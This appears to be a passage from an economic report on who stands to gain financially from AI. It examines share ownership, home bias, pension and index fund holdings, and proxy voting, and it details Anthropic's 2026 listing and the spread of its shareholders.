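British sources are weaker on this point. The regulator's survey records money in broad bands, so it shows who invests but not how much of the total each group owns. *Household total wealth in Great Britain* (2025), from the Office for National Statistics, covers April 2020 to March 2022 and gives wealth by type. Financial wealth outside pensions, which includes cash savings, was 14% of total wealth and private pensions were 35%, so most of the average British household's exposure to shares probably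 comes through a pension.

The available worldwide figures cover total wealth, not shares. The richest tenth of people hold about three quarters of the world's wealth, according to a World Inequality Lab estimate quoted by Voronoi, a data graphics site. The richest 1% hold almost half, according to a 2023 estimate from the bank UBS that Bostrom uses. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in every place with data for both, so the richest tenth very likely own well over three quarters of shares worldwide.

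### Home bias and claims on American companies

Shares give their owner a claim on AI profits only if some of them are in AI companies. Many of the leading developers are American, and savers everywhere hold far more of their own country's shares than its weight in the world market would suggest. Economists call this home bias. Likely causes are that people know their local companies better, foreign shares bring currency risk, and brokers and tax rules often make domestic shares cheaper to own.

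A common way to measure home bias is to divide the foreign part of a portfolio by the foreign part of the world market and subtract the result from one. Zero means no bias, and one means that people hold no foreign shares. For example, if a country's companies make up 2% of the world market and its savers keep 70% of their shares at home, foreign shares are 30% of their portfolios but 98% of the market. The measure is then 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.69.

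Home bias has a large effect on who gains from AI. Suppose American companies are 60% of the world market. A saver in the invented country who divides the foreign 30% of the portfolio by market value has about 18% of it in American companies, compared with 60% for someone with no home bias. If American AI companies rise sharply, the home-biased saver gains less than a third as much on the same investment. An American with the same habit gains more than someone with no home bias, because most AI companies are in the American market.

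Some savers outside the United States can get a stake in AI through domestic shares. Bostrom names SoftBank, a listed Japanese company, as an investor in private AI developers. A saver in Japan who invests mostly in domestic shares may own a little of an American AI company through SoftBank without having chosen it. A similar saver in Taiwan probably owns part of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

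Official statistics on foreign shareholders of American companies generally record the country where a fund or custodian is based, so it's hard to trace which countries' savers own the shares. Luxembourg, Ireland and the Cayman Islands appear to be very large owners, but much of the money belongs to people who live elsewhere.

### Would open ownership be more equal than an American project?

Bostrom claims that open investment would be less unequal than a nationalised American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.96 for the American project, with an equal stake for every American, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

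He bases his range of 0.90 to 0.92 on a 2022 Credit Suisse estimate that put the Gini coefficient of world wealth at 0.889, reasoning that financial assets are somewhat more concentrated than wealth in general. He describes the result as rough, since no standard database measures it, but we can check it against the surveys with a simple formula.

Line up everyone in the world from the smallest shareholding to the largest, and plot the running percentage of all shares that they own. This is the Lorenz curve, and the Gini coefficient is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under it. Let p be the fraction of people who own any shares, and H the Gini coefficient among those owners alone. The curve stays at zero for the first 1 − p of the line, because those people own nothing. Over the last p it follows the owners' own Lorenz curve, squeezed into a width of p. The area under the owners' curve is (1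 − H) ÷ 2 before squeezing and p(1 − H) ÷ 2 after it. Doubling this and subtracting it from one gives:

G = 1 − p(1 − H)

For the American project, p is 0.042, because Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, and H is 0, because they all have equal stakes. That gives 0.958, which Bostrom rounds to 0.96. Open investment is therefore more equal only if p(1 − H) is greater than 0.042.

| Fraction of people owning shares (p) | Gini among owners (H) | World Gini (G) | Compared with the American project |
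|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.91 | More equal |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Slightly more equal |
| 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.958 | The same |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.97 | Less equal |
| 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.977 | Less equal |
| 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.987 | Less equal |

If H were 0.80, Bostrom's figure would require nearly half the people in the world to own shares (first row).

The surveys point to a much lower p. The United States, the euro area, Britain and India together have about 27% of the world's people. If everyone in a shareholding household counts as an owner, the broadest percentages above put shareholders in these places at just under 6% of the world's people. For p to reach 0.21, about 21% of people elsewhere would also have to own shares. That is more than twice India's rate, and the remaining countries include Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia as well as Japan and Canada. If the rest of the world matched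 India, p would be about 0.13.

China is the biggest unknown in this estimate, since it has about a sixth of the world's people. But even if a fifth of Chinese people lived in shareholding households, p would rise only to about 0.145. Low-income countries may well lower p, because rural India, with 6%, is probably a better guide to them than India as a whole.

The euro area's median and mean holdings allow a rough estimate of H. If holdings follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve that economists often use for incomes and wealth, their spread, σ, depends only on the ratio of the mean to the median: σ² = 2 ln(61,200 ÷ 10,000). This makes σ about 1.9 and the Gini coefficient 0.82. The same calculation for American families that own shares directly, with a median of $30,000 and a mean of $524,300, gives 0.91. Both estimates are probably too low, because surveys miss the richest owners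 and real fortunes have a longer tail than the lognormal curve. H should be higher among all the world's shareholders than in a typical country, because the average American holding is much larger than the average Indian one.

With p at 0.13 and H between 0.82 and 0.90, world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.98, and Bostrom's ranking reverses. His estimate of 0.91 is hard to defend by lowering H, because with p at 0.13, H would have to be about 0.31. Shareholdings would then be spread more evenly among owners than household incomes are in the euro area, where the Gini coefficient is 0.46.

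The American data raise the same doubt. The Federal Reserve's figures by wealth group imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87 for shares within the United States, where ownership is unusually common. A worldwide figure of 0.90 would be at most 0.03 higher, which seems too small a gap when billions of people own no shares. The error seems to come from the step from wealth to shares. In the euro area the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.685, but for directly held shares the formula gives about 0.98, because so many people with a house and some savings own no shares.

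Counting pensions would help Bostrom's case. If 60% of people in the richest sixth of the world and 10% of everyone else had some claim on shares, including through pensions of every kind, p would be about 0.18. With H at 0.80, the world figure would then be 0.963, almost the same as the figure for the American project. But many of those pensions promise a fixed payment, so their members wouldn't gain from an AI boom.

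### Taxes and geographic spread

Bostrom expects taxes to widen the gap in favour of open investment, partly because governments outside the company's home country would tax their own residents' dividends and capital gains. On the numbers above there is no initial gap to widen, but taxes could easily create one. Spreading a fraction s of the profits equally over everyone in the world would multiply the Gini coefficient by (1 − s), so 2% would be enough to bring it from 0.977 to below 0.958.

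Actual tax revenue wouldn't be spread like that. If foreigners owned a fifth of an American AI company and their governments took a fifth of the gains, 4% of the profits would go to foreign treasuries, mostly in rich countries, where the shareholders live. A nationalised American project could also give 2% of its profits away as foreign aid, which would restore its lead. The comparison then depends on which arrangement is more likely to share profits with people who have no legal claim to them, which a Gini coefficient can't show.

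His other point, about geography, doesn't depend on the Gini coefficient. The American project scores well because 340 million people get identical stakes, even though everyone else gets nothing. Under open investment, about 13% of the world's people would have some stake, three times as many as under the American project.

Most of those stakes would be tiny. Suppose AGI earns $1 trillion for its owners. Each American would get about $2,900 under the American project. Under open investment, the average shareholder would get about $940 if all shareholders held AGI shares in proportion to their other holdings. The median shareholder would get only around $150, assuming holdings are as unequal as in the euro area. Someone in Pune with a small mutual fund investment would still gain a few dollars, as long as the fund buys American shares.

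## Pension and index funds: what fund records show

Retirement accounts hold about a third of America's listed shares, so many ordinary workers already own part of the AI companies. Most of them own very little, while better-paid workers have far larger balances. About a quarter of the shares in American retirement plans back pensions whose payments don't change with the market. Very few savers have any say in how their shares are voted.

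### Who holds American shares

The "household sector" held $47 trillion of the $111 trillion in shares outstanding at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *L.224 Corporate equities* (2026). The label is misleading because the sector includes charities and leaves out the shares that households own through mutual funds. It also combines ordinary brokerage accounts with individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people hold separately from any employer.

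Researchers at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, have re-sorted these totals by who ends up with the money. *Who Owns US Stock?* (Rosenthal and Burke, 2020) covers 2019, and *Who's Left to Tax?* (Rosenthal and Mucciolo, 2024) extends the work to the end of 2022. The researchers subtract the shares that companies own in each other, trace the shares inside mutual funds to the funds' owners, and exclude shares in foreign companies. To isolate listed shares, they also exclude private companies and foreign stakes of 10% or more, such as a German group's ownership of its American subsidiary.

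| Holder | All US shares, 2019 | All US shares, 2022 | Listed US shares, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | about 40% | 42% | 32% |
| American retirement accounts | about 30% | 27% | 34% |
| Americans' taxable accounts | about 25% | 27% | 28% |
| Non-profits and others | about 5% | 4% | 6% |

The last column is the one to use for AI companies that trade on an exchange. (A summary that Rosenthal and Mucciolo posted puts foreigners at 34% of listed shares instead of 32%, which changes little.)

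These figures are four years old, but the Fed's table allows a rough update. Foreigners' holdings were 27% of the value of listed American shares at the end of 2023 and 29% at the end of 2025, excluding exchange-traded and closed-end funds to avoid counting the same shares twice. This method is cruder than Rosenthal and Mucciolo's, so the level isn't comparable with theirs, but the increase suggests that the AI boom has not moved ownership towards American savers.

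The split also limits what a tax on shareholders could do. In 1965 taxable accounts held 79% of all American shares, but today a higher tax on dividends and capital gains would miss most shareholders, because retirement accounts are largely exempt and foreigners usually owe the United States nothing when they sell shares at a profit. A tax on companies still reaches every owner's share of the profits, because it is collected before the profits are distributed.

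### Who gains when a pension fund's shares rise

Members of a defined-contribution plan get the whole gain, less the income tax they pay when they withdraw money from a traditional account.

In a defined-benefit plan, a gain on AI shares lowers what the sponsor must pay in. Suppose a state's teachers' fund has $100 billion in assets and owes $120 billion in pensions, so the state must contribute another $20 billion over the coming years. If the fund holds $8 billion in AI shares and they double, the gap falls to $12 billion. The teachers get nothing extra unless the state decides to share the gain. If AI shares crash, the state has to make up the loss.

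For this reason, Rosenthal and Mucciolo note that taxpayers could count as the real owners of the shares in public-sector defined-benefit plans. Defined-benefit plans hold about a quarter of the shares in retirement accounts, and government plans hold about three quarters of those. If the same proportions apply to listed shares, each extra dollar of share value gives roughly 32 cents to foreigners, 28 cents to Americans' taxable accounts, 26 cents to personal retirement accounts, 6 cents to governments that sponsor pensions, 2 cents to private employers that sponsor them, and 6 cents to non-profits and other holders.

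American households directly get about 54 cents of each dollar of gains. The richest tenth of households own about 82% of household shares, including those in retirement accounts, so they get about 44 cents and everyone else gets about 10. On a $1 trillion gain, that averages about $32,500 for each household in the top tenth and $790 for each of the others.

The 6 cents that go to governments would come to about $470 per household if governments passed the gain on evenly, through lower taxes or better services. Households in the bottom half would probably get more this way than from shares of their own. This is in effect an unplanned public fund, and it has drawbacks. The money arrives slowly, as smaller pension contributions, and it goes to places with large pension funds. Governments may well spend it in ways that do little for poor households.

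In 1965, defined-benefit plans held more than 70% of the shares in retirement accounts. Their portion of all American shares peaked at 22% in 1985 and fell to 7% in 2022. An AI boom or crash would therefore affect workers with personal accounts more directly than it would have affected their parents.

### How retirement wealth is spread

The Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts break down both kinds of workplace pension by the same wealth groups they use for shares. The table shows the pension figures for early 2026 beside the figures for shares from late 2025.

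| Wealth group | Defined-contribution pensions | Defined-benefit pensions | Shares and mutual funds outside workplace pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 23.6% |
| Next 0.9% | 10.6% | 5.0% | 26.6% |
| Next 9% | 43.5% | 38.6% | 37.1% |
| Next 40% | 39.5% | 52.1% | 11.6% |
| Bottom half | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The defined-contribution column comes from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) and its companion series for the next 40%, the next 0.9% and the top 0.1%. The defined-benefit column comes from the matching series for the bottom 50%, the next 9%, the next 0.9% and the top 0.1%. The remaining figure in each pension column is 100% minus the other four.

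Workplace accounts spread ownership more widely than brokerage accounts do. The very rich hold little of the wealth in them, because the law caps contributions. The 40% of households below the richest tenth have more than three times as large a share of defined-contribution wealth as of stocks held outside workplace pensions. But the richest tenth have 55% of defined-contribution wealth, and the bottom half have about 5%. IRAs are probably more concentrated, because most of their growth has come from people moving large balances out of employers' plans. The Fed counts stocks in IRAs with households' other stocks, so the last column already includes some retirement money.

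The bottom half of households had $758 billion in defined-contribution plans in the second quarter of 2026, or about $11,200 per household. The next 40% had $5.7 trillion, about $105,000 each, and the next 9% had $6.2 trillion, about $509,000 each. These amounts include bonds and cash as well as shares.

The growth of these balances is the best evidence for the pension route. Between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2026, which covers nearly the whole AI boom, workplace accounts grew by 62% for the bottom half and 66% for the next 40%, compared with 51% for the 9% above them. Outside workplace pensions, that 40% fell behind over much the same period. Part of the difference comes from new contributions, which raise a small balance by a larger percentage than a large one. All these figures are projections from the Fed's 2022 survey. Still, steady saving from wages let people outside the top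 tenth keep up.

### One typical account

Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026) covers 4.6 million accounts in the workplace plans the company administers. At the end of 2025, the average balance was $167,970 and the median was $44,115. About a quarter of the accounts held less than $10,000, while 18% held $250,000 or more. About three quarters held less than the average, so the average is a poor guide to what an ordinary saver has.

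Working out how much of an account is in AI companies takes three steps. Vanguard's plans hold 76% of their money in shares. Rosenthal and Mucciolo assume that 28% of Americans' shares are in foreign companies, which leaves 72% in American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom made up a little under 30% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, at the end of 2025. Rounding that up to 30%:

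AI holding = balance × 0.76 × 0.72 × 0.30 = about 16% of the balance

The median account therefore has about $7,200 in AI companies, and its owner would gain that much if those companies doubled in value and nothing else changed.

| Worker's income | Median balance | Gain if AI companies double |
|---|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | $3,489 | $570 |
| $30,000–$49,999 | $11,659 | $1,900 |
| $50,000–$74,999 | $29,033 | $4,800 |
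| $75,000–$99,999 | $56,115 | $9,200 |
| $100,000–$149,999 | $103,396 | $17,000 |
| $150,000 or more | $230,536 | $38,000 |

The median member of these plans earns $90,000, so $7,200 is a bit less than a month's pay before tax. For the gain to match a year's pay, the AI companies would have to become about 13 times as valuable. The table also shows that balances are more unequal than wages. The top group earns perhaps five times as much as workers on $30,000 to $49,999 but has twenty times the balance. Higher earners save a larger fraction of their pay. Of those earning over $150,000, 51% contribute the legal maximum, compared with fewer than 0.5% of those earning under $50,000.

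The 16% is a rough average. It leaves out foreign AI and chip companies, which would raise it a little, and AI companies that are still private or too recently listed to qualify for an index. Vanguard's data also cover only what each person has saved with one employer, so someone with several old accounts appears to have saved less than they have.

People without an account aren't in the table at all. About 70% of American private-sector workers had access to a defined-contribution plan in 2025, and 83% of the eligible workers in Vanguard's plans took part. If that rate held everywhere, some 58% of private-sector workers would be in a plan. Vanguard's figures suggest who the others are. The median eligible worker who stayed out earned $42,000, less than half the median member's pay. (Plans that enrol people automatically do much better, with 94% taking part against 64% elsewhere.)

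People also withdraw savings when they need cash. The proportion of members making a hardship withdrawal, an early withdrawal for an urgent need, rose from 2% in 2021 to 6% in 2025, when the median amount was $1,900. Among people who had left their employer and could take their money out, 17% cashed out, but only 3% of the money left the system, so most of them must have had small balances. If AI put many people out of work, those with the least saved would presumably sell first and miss any later gains.

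### Pensions in other countries

A country can have generous pensions with almost no shares behind them. Germany relies mostly on a pay-as-you-go system, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners and no fund of shares builds up. By the OECD's measure, its funded pensions hold assets worth roughly a tenth of a year's national output or less, while those of Denmark, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and the United States hold assets worth more than a year's output. A German worker may therefore gain almost nothing from an AI boom through their pension.

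Large pension assets don't guarantee that members gain when share prices rise. Dutch funds have long been among the biggest in the world relative to the economy, but they mostly promised a set income. The Netherlands is moving its workplace pensions to a system in which payments follow investment returns, with a deadline of 2028. Dutch workers' pensions will then depend much more directly on share prices than they did ten years ago, although the funds may own much the same shares.

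Coverage is the larger problem in poor countries. The International Labour Organization estimates that about 2 billion people, nearly 60% of the world's workers, have informal jobs, which usually come without pension contributions. In many low-income countries, only a small minority of workers pay into any pension, so most have no claim on the AI shares that pension funds hold.

Australia and Sweden come closest to making every worker a shareholder. Australian employers must pay a percentage of each employee's wages into a personal investment account, under a system called superannuation. The rate started at 3% in 1992 and reached 12% in July 2025. The average member of a Vanguard plan saves about the same share, 12.1% including the employer's contribution, but the Australian system also covers low-paid workers such as cleaners and shop assistants. Roughly half of the money is invested in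 Australian and foreign shares.

Sweden's version is smaller and spreads contributions more evenly. It puts 2.5% of pensionable pay into a personal account, which savers can't withdraw from before retirement age. Pay above a ceiling earns no further contributions, so the highest earners get only about 50% more than someone on a middle wage. People who don't choose a fund get AP7 Såfa, a state-run default that invests entirely in global shares until the saver turns 55 and then gradually adds bonds. They therefore own AI companies roughly in proportion to those companies' share of the world market.

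Neither country's experience proves that such accounts make wealth much more equal, though the arithmetic is favourable. If contributions were a flat percentage of pay and the best-paid tenth earned 30% of all wages, that tenth would get about 30% of the gains. By comparison, the richest tenth of Americans hold 55% of workplace accounts and about 82% of all household shares. Real accounts are less equal than the flat-rate example, because high earners have longer careers and, in Australia, make voluntary contributions to get tax breaks. In surveys, the richest tenth hold somewhat under half of household wealth in Australia and about two thirds in the United States. But housing explains a good part of that difference, and Australia's wealth distribution without superannuation can't be observed. Sweden looks very unequal on the usual measures of wealth, but most of these leave out pension rights,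 and including them would make it look less unequal.

Both systems also depend on wages, so they would do little for young people whose careers AI prevented, unless the government paid in on their behalf.

### Who votes the shares

A saver in an index fund gets the returns, but the fund manager normally casts the votes. The three largest index managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) estimates their combined stake at 15% to 16% of the S&P 500, while *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) estimates it at roughly 20% of the American stock market.

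Their voting power is larger than their stake because many other shareholders don't vote. About 71% of individual shareholders and 9% of institutions don't use their votes. Suppose individuals hold 30% of a company and institutions 70%. Turnout is then 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.70 × 0.91, or about 72%, and a 20% stake becomes about 28% of the votes cast. The real figures are similar. Bebchuk and Hirst, whose research the Harvard forum cites, found that BlackRock and Vanguard alone cast more than 20% of the votes in 2021.

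The three managers mostly use this power to support existing directors and management. In 2025 Vanguard voted for 8.6% of dissident shareholders' board candidates, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%, according to Goswami. The ten largest American asset managers have backed company management more often than the next 40 in every year covered by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Average support for environmental and social shareholder proposals fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025. A proposal about the safety or social effects of AI would probably belong to that category.

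Regulators are now pushing the managers to do less to influence companies. In October 2026 the SEC decided not to charge the three firms over their part in a 2021 shareholder revolt at ExxonMobil, but warned them about it (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). The warning put at risk their right to use a short disclosure form for large shareholders who don't seek to influence control of a company. On 1 December, the SEC told managers of index funds that they need not vote at all if their clients agree (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

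If the three managers stopped voting, their savers would not gain a say in the company, and everyone else's votes would count for more. In the invented company above, a founder with 10% of the shares casts about 14% of the votes. If the managers don't vote their 20% stake, the founder casts 19%.

Alternatively, a fund can pass votes through to savers by letting them choose from a menu of voting policies, which it applies to their portion of its shares. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. In a Vanguard-commissioned survey of 914 investors, 85% said managers should take their preferences into account.

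Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 investors in July in its scheme for choosing how their funds vote, six times as many as a year before, with $151 billion between them. The scheme is open to about $4 trillion of assets, so more than 96% of the eligible money was not taking part. Of the participating money, 38% chose to vote with the company's board and 28% chose the fund's own policy, which applies by default. Only about 1.3% of the eligible money followed any other policy. Participants also seem to be well off, with an average of about $298,000 each, although the total may include money from the nearly 80 employers' retirement plans that have signed up.

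The menu covers general approaches to voting, so a saver can't use it to vote on a particular decision at an AI company. At Alphabet and Meta, founders hold special shares that carry most of the votes, so they would win even if every index fund voted against them.

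## Who owned the AI companies before the public could buy: share registers and listings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already worth about $1.5 trillion when it began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Until then, its owners were founders, staff, venture funds, large technology companies and a few state investment funds, and together they had gained roughly $1.25 trillion. The shares sold to the public had gained about $43 billion by early December.

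### How the value grew while Anthropic was private

Investors bought into Anthropic in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Later funding rounds valued the company at $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The November public offering, at $83 a share, valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times its valuation 20 months earlier. Claude was already well known during those months, but hardly any ordinary savers could buy the shares.

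Some of the increase was new money, because each valuation includes the cash that investors have just put in. Each round also dilutes the existing shares by creating new ones. Three investors in the private rounds had therefore made about 15 times their money by the listing, not 24 times, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026).

Subtracting the money that investors put in gives a rough figure for the gain. Anthropic raised about $0.12 trillion at the listing, and PitchBook (2026), a data company that covers private markets, counts about $0.13 trillion of capital before that:

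gain before listing = $1.5 trillion − $0.12 trillion − $0.13 trillion = about $1.25 trillion

Anthropic's share price had reached $121.04 by the close on 3 December, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). The rise added about another $0.7 trillion, mostly for people who owned shares before the listing. The shares sold in the offering account for about 2% of the total gains Anthropic's owners had made by then.

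Even accredited investors, who may buy shares in private companies, couldn't freely buy Anthropic's. Forge Global, a marketplace for such shares, handles only sales that the company approves, and Anthropic warned that it would treat unapproved transfers as void.

Some governments invested before the public could. Forge Global lists Singapore's GIC and Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority among Anthropic's private investors. Singapore's citizens therefore had a claim on Anthropic, through their government's funds, before most Americans could buy shares.

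### Two ways to count the shares

Newspapers published two values for Anthropic at the end of its first trading day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at $1.75 trillion, while Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) put it at $1.27 trillion. Both are right, because they are based on different share counts. The smaller figure includes only shares that Anthropic has already issued. The larger, "fully diluted" figure also includes shares that could be created when staff use their stock options and lenders swap their loans for shares.

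The published totals imply about 18 billion potential shares and 13.25 billion issued ones. The table applies both counts to each price.

| Moment | Price per share | All potential shares | Issued shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
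| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $1.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

Mixing the two counts can be misleading. Cameron writes that the company's value passed $2 trillion on the first day and then fell to $1.27 trillion, which implies a loss of more than a third, but the share price fell 13% between the first trade and the close. Private funding rounds usually count all potential shares, so the $61.5 billion and $965 billion valuations are best compared with the $1.5 trillion figure.

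### Who held the shares at the listing

Amazon had the largest stake in Anthropic. From 2023 it lent the company money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares at a preset price. That price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, those shares were worth about 40 or 16 times what Amazon paid. Amazon has converted only some of the notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake from just under 15% to just under 24%, which works out to about 1.6 billion more shares.

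Amazon's and Google's holdings below come from *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, and the staff figures come from Cameron. The percentages and the last row are my calculations.

| Holder | Issued shares | Percentage of issued shares | Percentage of all potential shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | 20% |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | 10% |
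| Seven founders | 1.67 billion | 13% | 9% |
| Staff options and other share awards | not yet issued | 0% | 16% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | 8.5% | 6% |
| Six other suppliers of chips and cloud computing | 0.19 billion | 1.5% | 1% |
| Everyone else | 6.55 billion | 49% | 38% |

"Everyone else" includes more than 400 venture investors, none with more than 5%, as well as sovereign funds, fund managers and staff who already own shares outright. At the offering price, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock and Bessemer about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Venture funds mostly invest other people's money. A Menlo partner told CNBC that the firm's job is to return money to foundations and endowments, and that more than five of its investors had each received over $1 billion. Some of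 the gain therefore goes to universities and charities, though probably not in proportion to need.

Before the listing, savers could own part of Anthropic indirectly through Amazon and Google, which are listed companies. The two companies' issued shares in Anthropic were worth about $330 billion on 20 November. If the S&P 500 companies were worth a combined total of about $60 trillion, someone with $10,000 in a fund tracking the index owned about $55 of Anthropic. By the same estimate, the median account in Vanguard's workplace plans, with about $24,000 in American shares, held about $130.

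Counting Amazon's unconverted notes, the two companies made roughly three tenths of the $1.25 trillion gain. Households outside the richest tenth get about 10 cents of each dollar that listed American companies gain, so the average household in that group gained about $300 through the two companies. It would have gained about $1,000 if Anthropic had listed at the start with the same spread of owners as other listed companies. The long private period cost that household at most about $700, and the true cost is lower because founders and staff would have kept large stakes in a listed Anthropic too.

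People who buy Anthropic shares now get a claim on the profits but little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing, shows that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Amazon's and Google's shares carry almost no votes.

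### Anthropic's staff and the poorest third of households

According to Cameron, Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At the first day's close, the options and awards were worth about $270 billion, and the founders' shares were worth another $163 billion.

That evening the financier Steven Rattner posted a chart comparing the two groups' combined wealth with that of the poorest third of American households. Herbst (2026), in *Fourteen to One*, gives the figures as $433 billion for about 5,300 founders and staff and $432 billion for about 45 million households, an average of $9,600 per household. The founders and staff fell behind a day later, when Anthropic's share price dropped 8.5%, but at the 3 December price they were well ahead again, with about $550 billion.

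More than 5,300 people probably share the money in the chart, because Cameron's account covers former employees as well as current ones. Some of the awards may also depend on staff staying longer. The households' total is low partly because some of them owe more than they own. The $433 billion was less than 1% of the $60.3 trillion that the richest 1% of households owned in June. The chart is better evidence of how little the poorest third have than of how far one company's staff could shift the national distribution.

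Anthropic's staff, excluding the founders, held shares worth an average of more than $44 million at the offering price, but the amounts varied widely. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, cites an estimate by the investment firm Hill that 598 of them had at least $100 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges aren't legally binding.

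The government will take a good part of the staff's gains, because much of this kind of pay is taxed as income. If income tax took a third of the $270 billion, it would raise $90 billion, or about $670 for every household in the country. That is more than twice what the average household outside the top tenth gained through Amazon and Google.

### Who bought at the offering price

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public and raised $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). Nearly all the shares were new, so the money went to the company. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million, almost exactly the number the seven founders sold. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

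Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offering price on the first day, so the company gave up roughly $20 billion that investors would have been willing to pay (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*). Most of that money went to big institutions and favoured retail clients, and about $4.4 billion went to the seven technology companies.

An ordinary saver who placed an order for the first morning probably did much worse. The first trade was at $111.50, and anyone who paid that had lost 20% by the end of the next day. By 3 December they were 9% ahead, compared with 46% for those who had bought at $83. Dina reports that many hedge funds also missed out on the offering and paid the opening price, and that early staff sold about $25 billion of stock. Insiders usually have to wait months to sell, but Ritter told Tully that Anthropic was unique in letting a large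 amount of staff and investor stock trade immediately.

### SpaceX, OpenAI and the companies that listed early

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. Investors can't buy shares in xAI without also buying the rocket business. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), so the public bought only about 4% of it. Its shares rose 19% on the first day, which took the company to $2.1 trillion. Musk became the world's first trillionaire that day, according to Herbst. By mid-November SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion, so someone who bought at the end of the first day had lost about 7%.

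OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. It filed draft listing papers confidentially in June 2026 and said a listing might take a while, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. When it restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation owned about 26%, Microsoft owned about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. New investors have probably reduced those percentages since. Microsoft is listed, so savers have an indirect stake in OpenAI, as they had in Anthropic.

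Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed long before the AI boom, when they were small.

| Company | Year listed | Value at listing | Value in late 2026 | Value at listing as a percentage of latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1999 | under $1 billion | $3.6 trillion | under 0.1% |
| Alphabet (as Google) | 2004 | about $23 billion | over $1.6 trillion | under 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 69% |
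| SpaceX | 2026 | $1.77 trillion | $1.95 trillion | 91% |

The comparison favors the older companies, because they have had two decades to grow since listing. But Anthropic has much less room to grow. Alphabet is worth at least 70 times its offering value. To match that, Anthropic would have to be worth at least $105 trillion, while all the companies in the S&P 500 are together worth roughly $60 trillion.

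Private ownership is not the main reason AI gains have gone to so few people. Nvidia was worth about $420 billion when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and has gained around $3.2 trillion since, about two and a half times Anthropic's whole gain before listing. Anyone with a broker or an index fund could have shared in Nvidia's gain, but most of it went to the richest tenth of households because they owned most of the shares.

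### How index funds come to own a new giant

An index fund buys a new company only once the index provider adds it to the index. When weighting companies, most providers count only the shares that outsiders can trade. A company worth $1 trillion that has sold a tenth of its shares would enter such an index as if it were worth about $100 billion.

Index providers also make new companies wait. The S&P 500, which many workplace pension funds track, requires at least 12 months of trading, according to *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (Terzo, 2026). It also requires recent profits. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of how it accounts for its convertible notes, so it may have to wait longer than a year.

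The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, now admits very large newly listed companies much sooner than it used to. Its "Fast Entry" rule, which SpaceX used earlier in 2026, lets them join after as few as 15 trading days. Anthropic will join on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). It also looked likely to join the Russell 1000, a broader index of American companies, on 11 December, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

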